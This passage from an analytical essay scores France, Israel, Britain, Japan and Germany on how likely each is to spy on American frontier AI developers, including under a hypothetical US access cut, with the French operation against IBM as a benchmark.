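- **Need:** the state lacks something important that American developers have.
- **Denied access:** it cannot buy or license what it wants.
- **National champion:** a company at home could use stolen methods or weights.
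- **Capable services:** its intelligence agencies could carry out the operation.
- **Low cost if caught:** it has little to fear from Washington's reaction.

Each condition scores 0 if it is mostly absent, 1 if it partly holds and 2 if it clearly holds. The scores are judgements, and another reader could reasonably change several of them by a point. The last column assumes that the US government again cuts foreigners off from the best models, this time for six months and with Americans keeping access.

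| | Need | Denied access | National champion | Capable services | Low cost if caught | Total now | Total after a long cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| Israel | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| Britain | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Japan | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Germany | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

All five countries rely on American companies for the most capable models. Israel scores higher on need because it has urgent military uses for them. The zeros for denied access reflect the return of Fable 5 in July, but they are slightly too low for any country whose agencies want Mythos and cannot get it.

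France and Japan each score 2 for having a national champion, France because of Mistral and Japan because of the progress that American officials described to Axios. Britain has extensive expertise, but its most famous AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company, which would be an awkward recipient of secrets stolen from its competitors. Israel has able start-ups and arms makers but no developer of Mistral's standing. Germany's best-known candidate, Aleph Alpha, stopped competing in 2024 to build ever larger general models.

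The scores for intelligence services are based partly on reputation. In a survey of spies and experts by the French magazine L'Express, cited by Infobae, Britain's MI6 ranked first among European foreign intelligence services and France's DGSE second. Israel's score is based on its record. Japan is building a foreign intelligence system almost from scratch. Its officers cannot work under cover abroad, and its agencies share intelligence partly on paper. Germany's BND is capable but has tighter legal limits than the French and British services.

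How much an ally would lose if caught spying on a frontier AI developer is the most speculative part of this comparison. Britain would risk the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing system, which it needs more than any AI model. Germany and Japan rely on American intelligence and military protection. France is more self-sufficient, and earlier exposures of its spying did it little harm. Israel has survived worse spying scandals than France, but it depends on American weapons.

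A long ban on access would raise every country's score for denied access from 0 to 2. Washington could also no longer deter spying by threatening to withdraw access, because it would already have done so. That was probably the most serious threat left against France, so France's score for low cost would rise to 2. The other four countries would still have a lot to lose. The ban would therefore increase the temptation most for France, which has the best combination of a capable service and a company that could use the results.

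The French operation against IBM in the late 1980s would score 8 on the same scale. Bull badly needed the technology, the state owned most of the company, the service was capable, and France eventually suffered little for it. Only denied access was missing, since IBM later licensed some of its technology to Bull. The case provides a reference point for the totals, but it doesn't validate the scale, because the conditions come partly from it. France scores below 8 today and would score above 8 after a long loss of access.

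Adding up the points also treats the conditions as interchangeable, but a country without a capable intelligence service cannot make up for that with a good national champion. Japan's reduced score of 5 is therefore less worrying than Britain's current 4. A stricter test could require at least 1 point for services before counting anything else, which would exclude Japan until its reforms take effect.

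The ranking changes again for Washington's plans, the secret that allies most probably want. A government doesn't need a national champion to benefit from knowing them, and it can't buy them, even if the market for models is open. On the remaining factors of need, services and cost, Israel scores 5, France 4, Britain 3, Germany 2 and Japan 1, before any cut in access. Israel reportedly eavesdropped on American officials during the talks with Iran, which was the same sort of collection on a different subject.

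The table includes five countries because they have long records of espionage, good intelligence services or strong industries. It leaves out Saudi Arabia, although the only person publicly accused of bugging a frontier AI developer is a Saudi citizen. Saudi Arabia is wealthy, is building its AI industry quickly and is trying to bring its engineers home to help, so it might score as high on need as any of the five.
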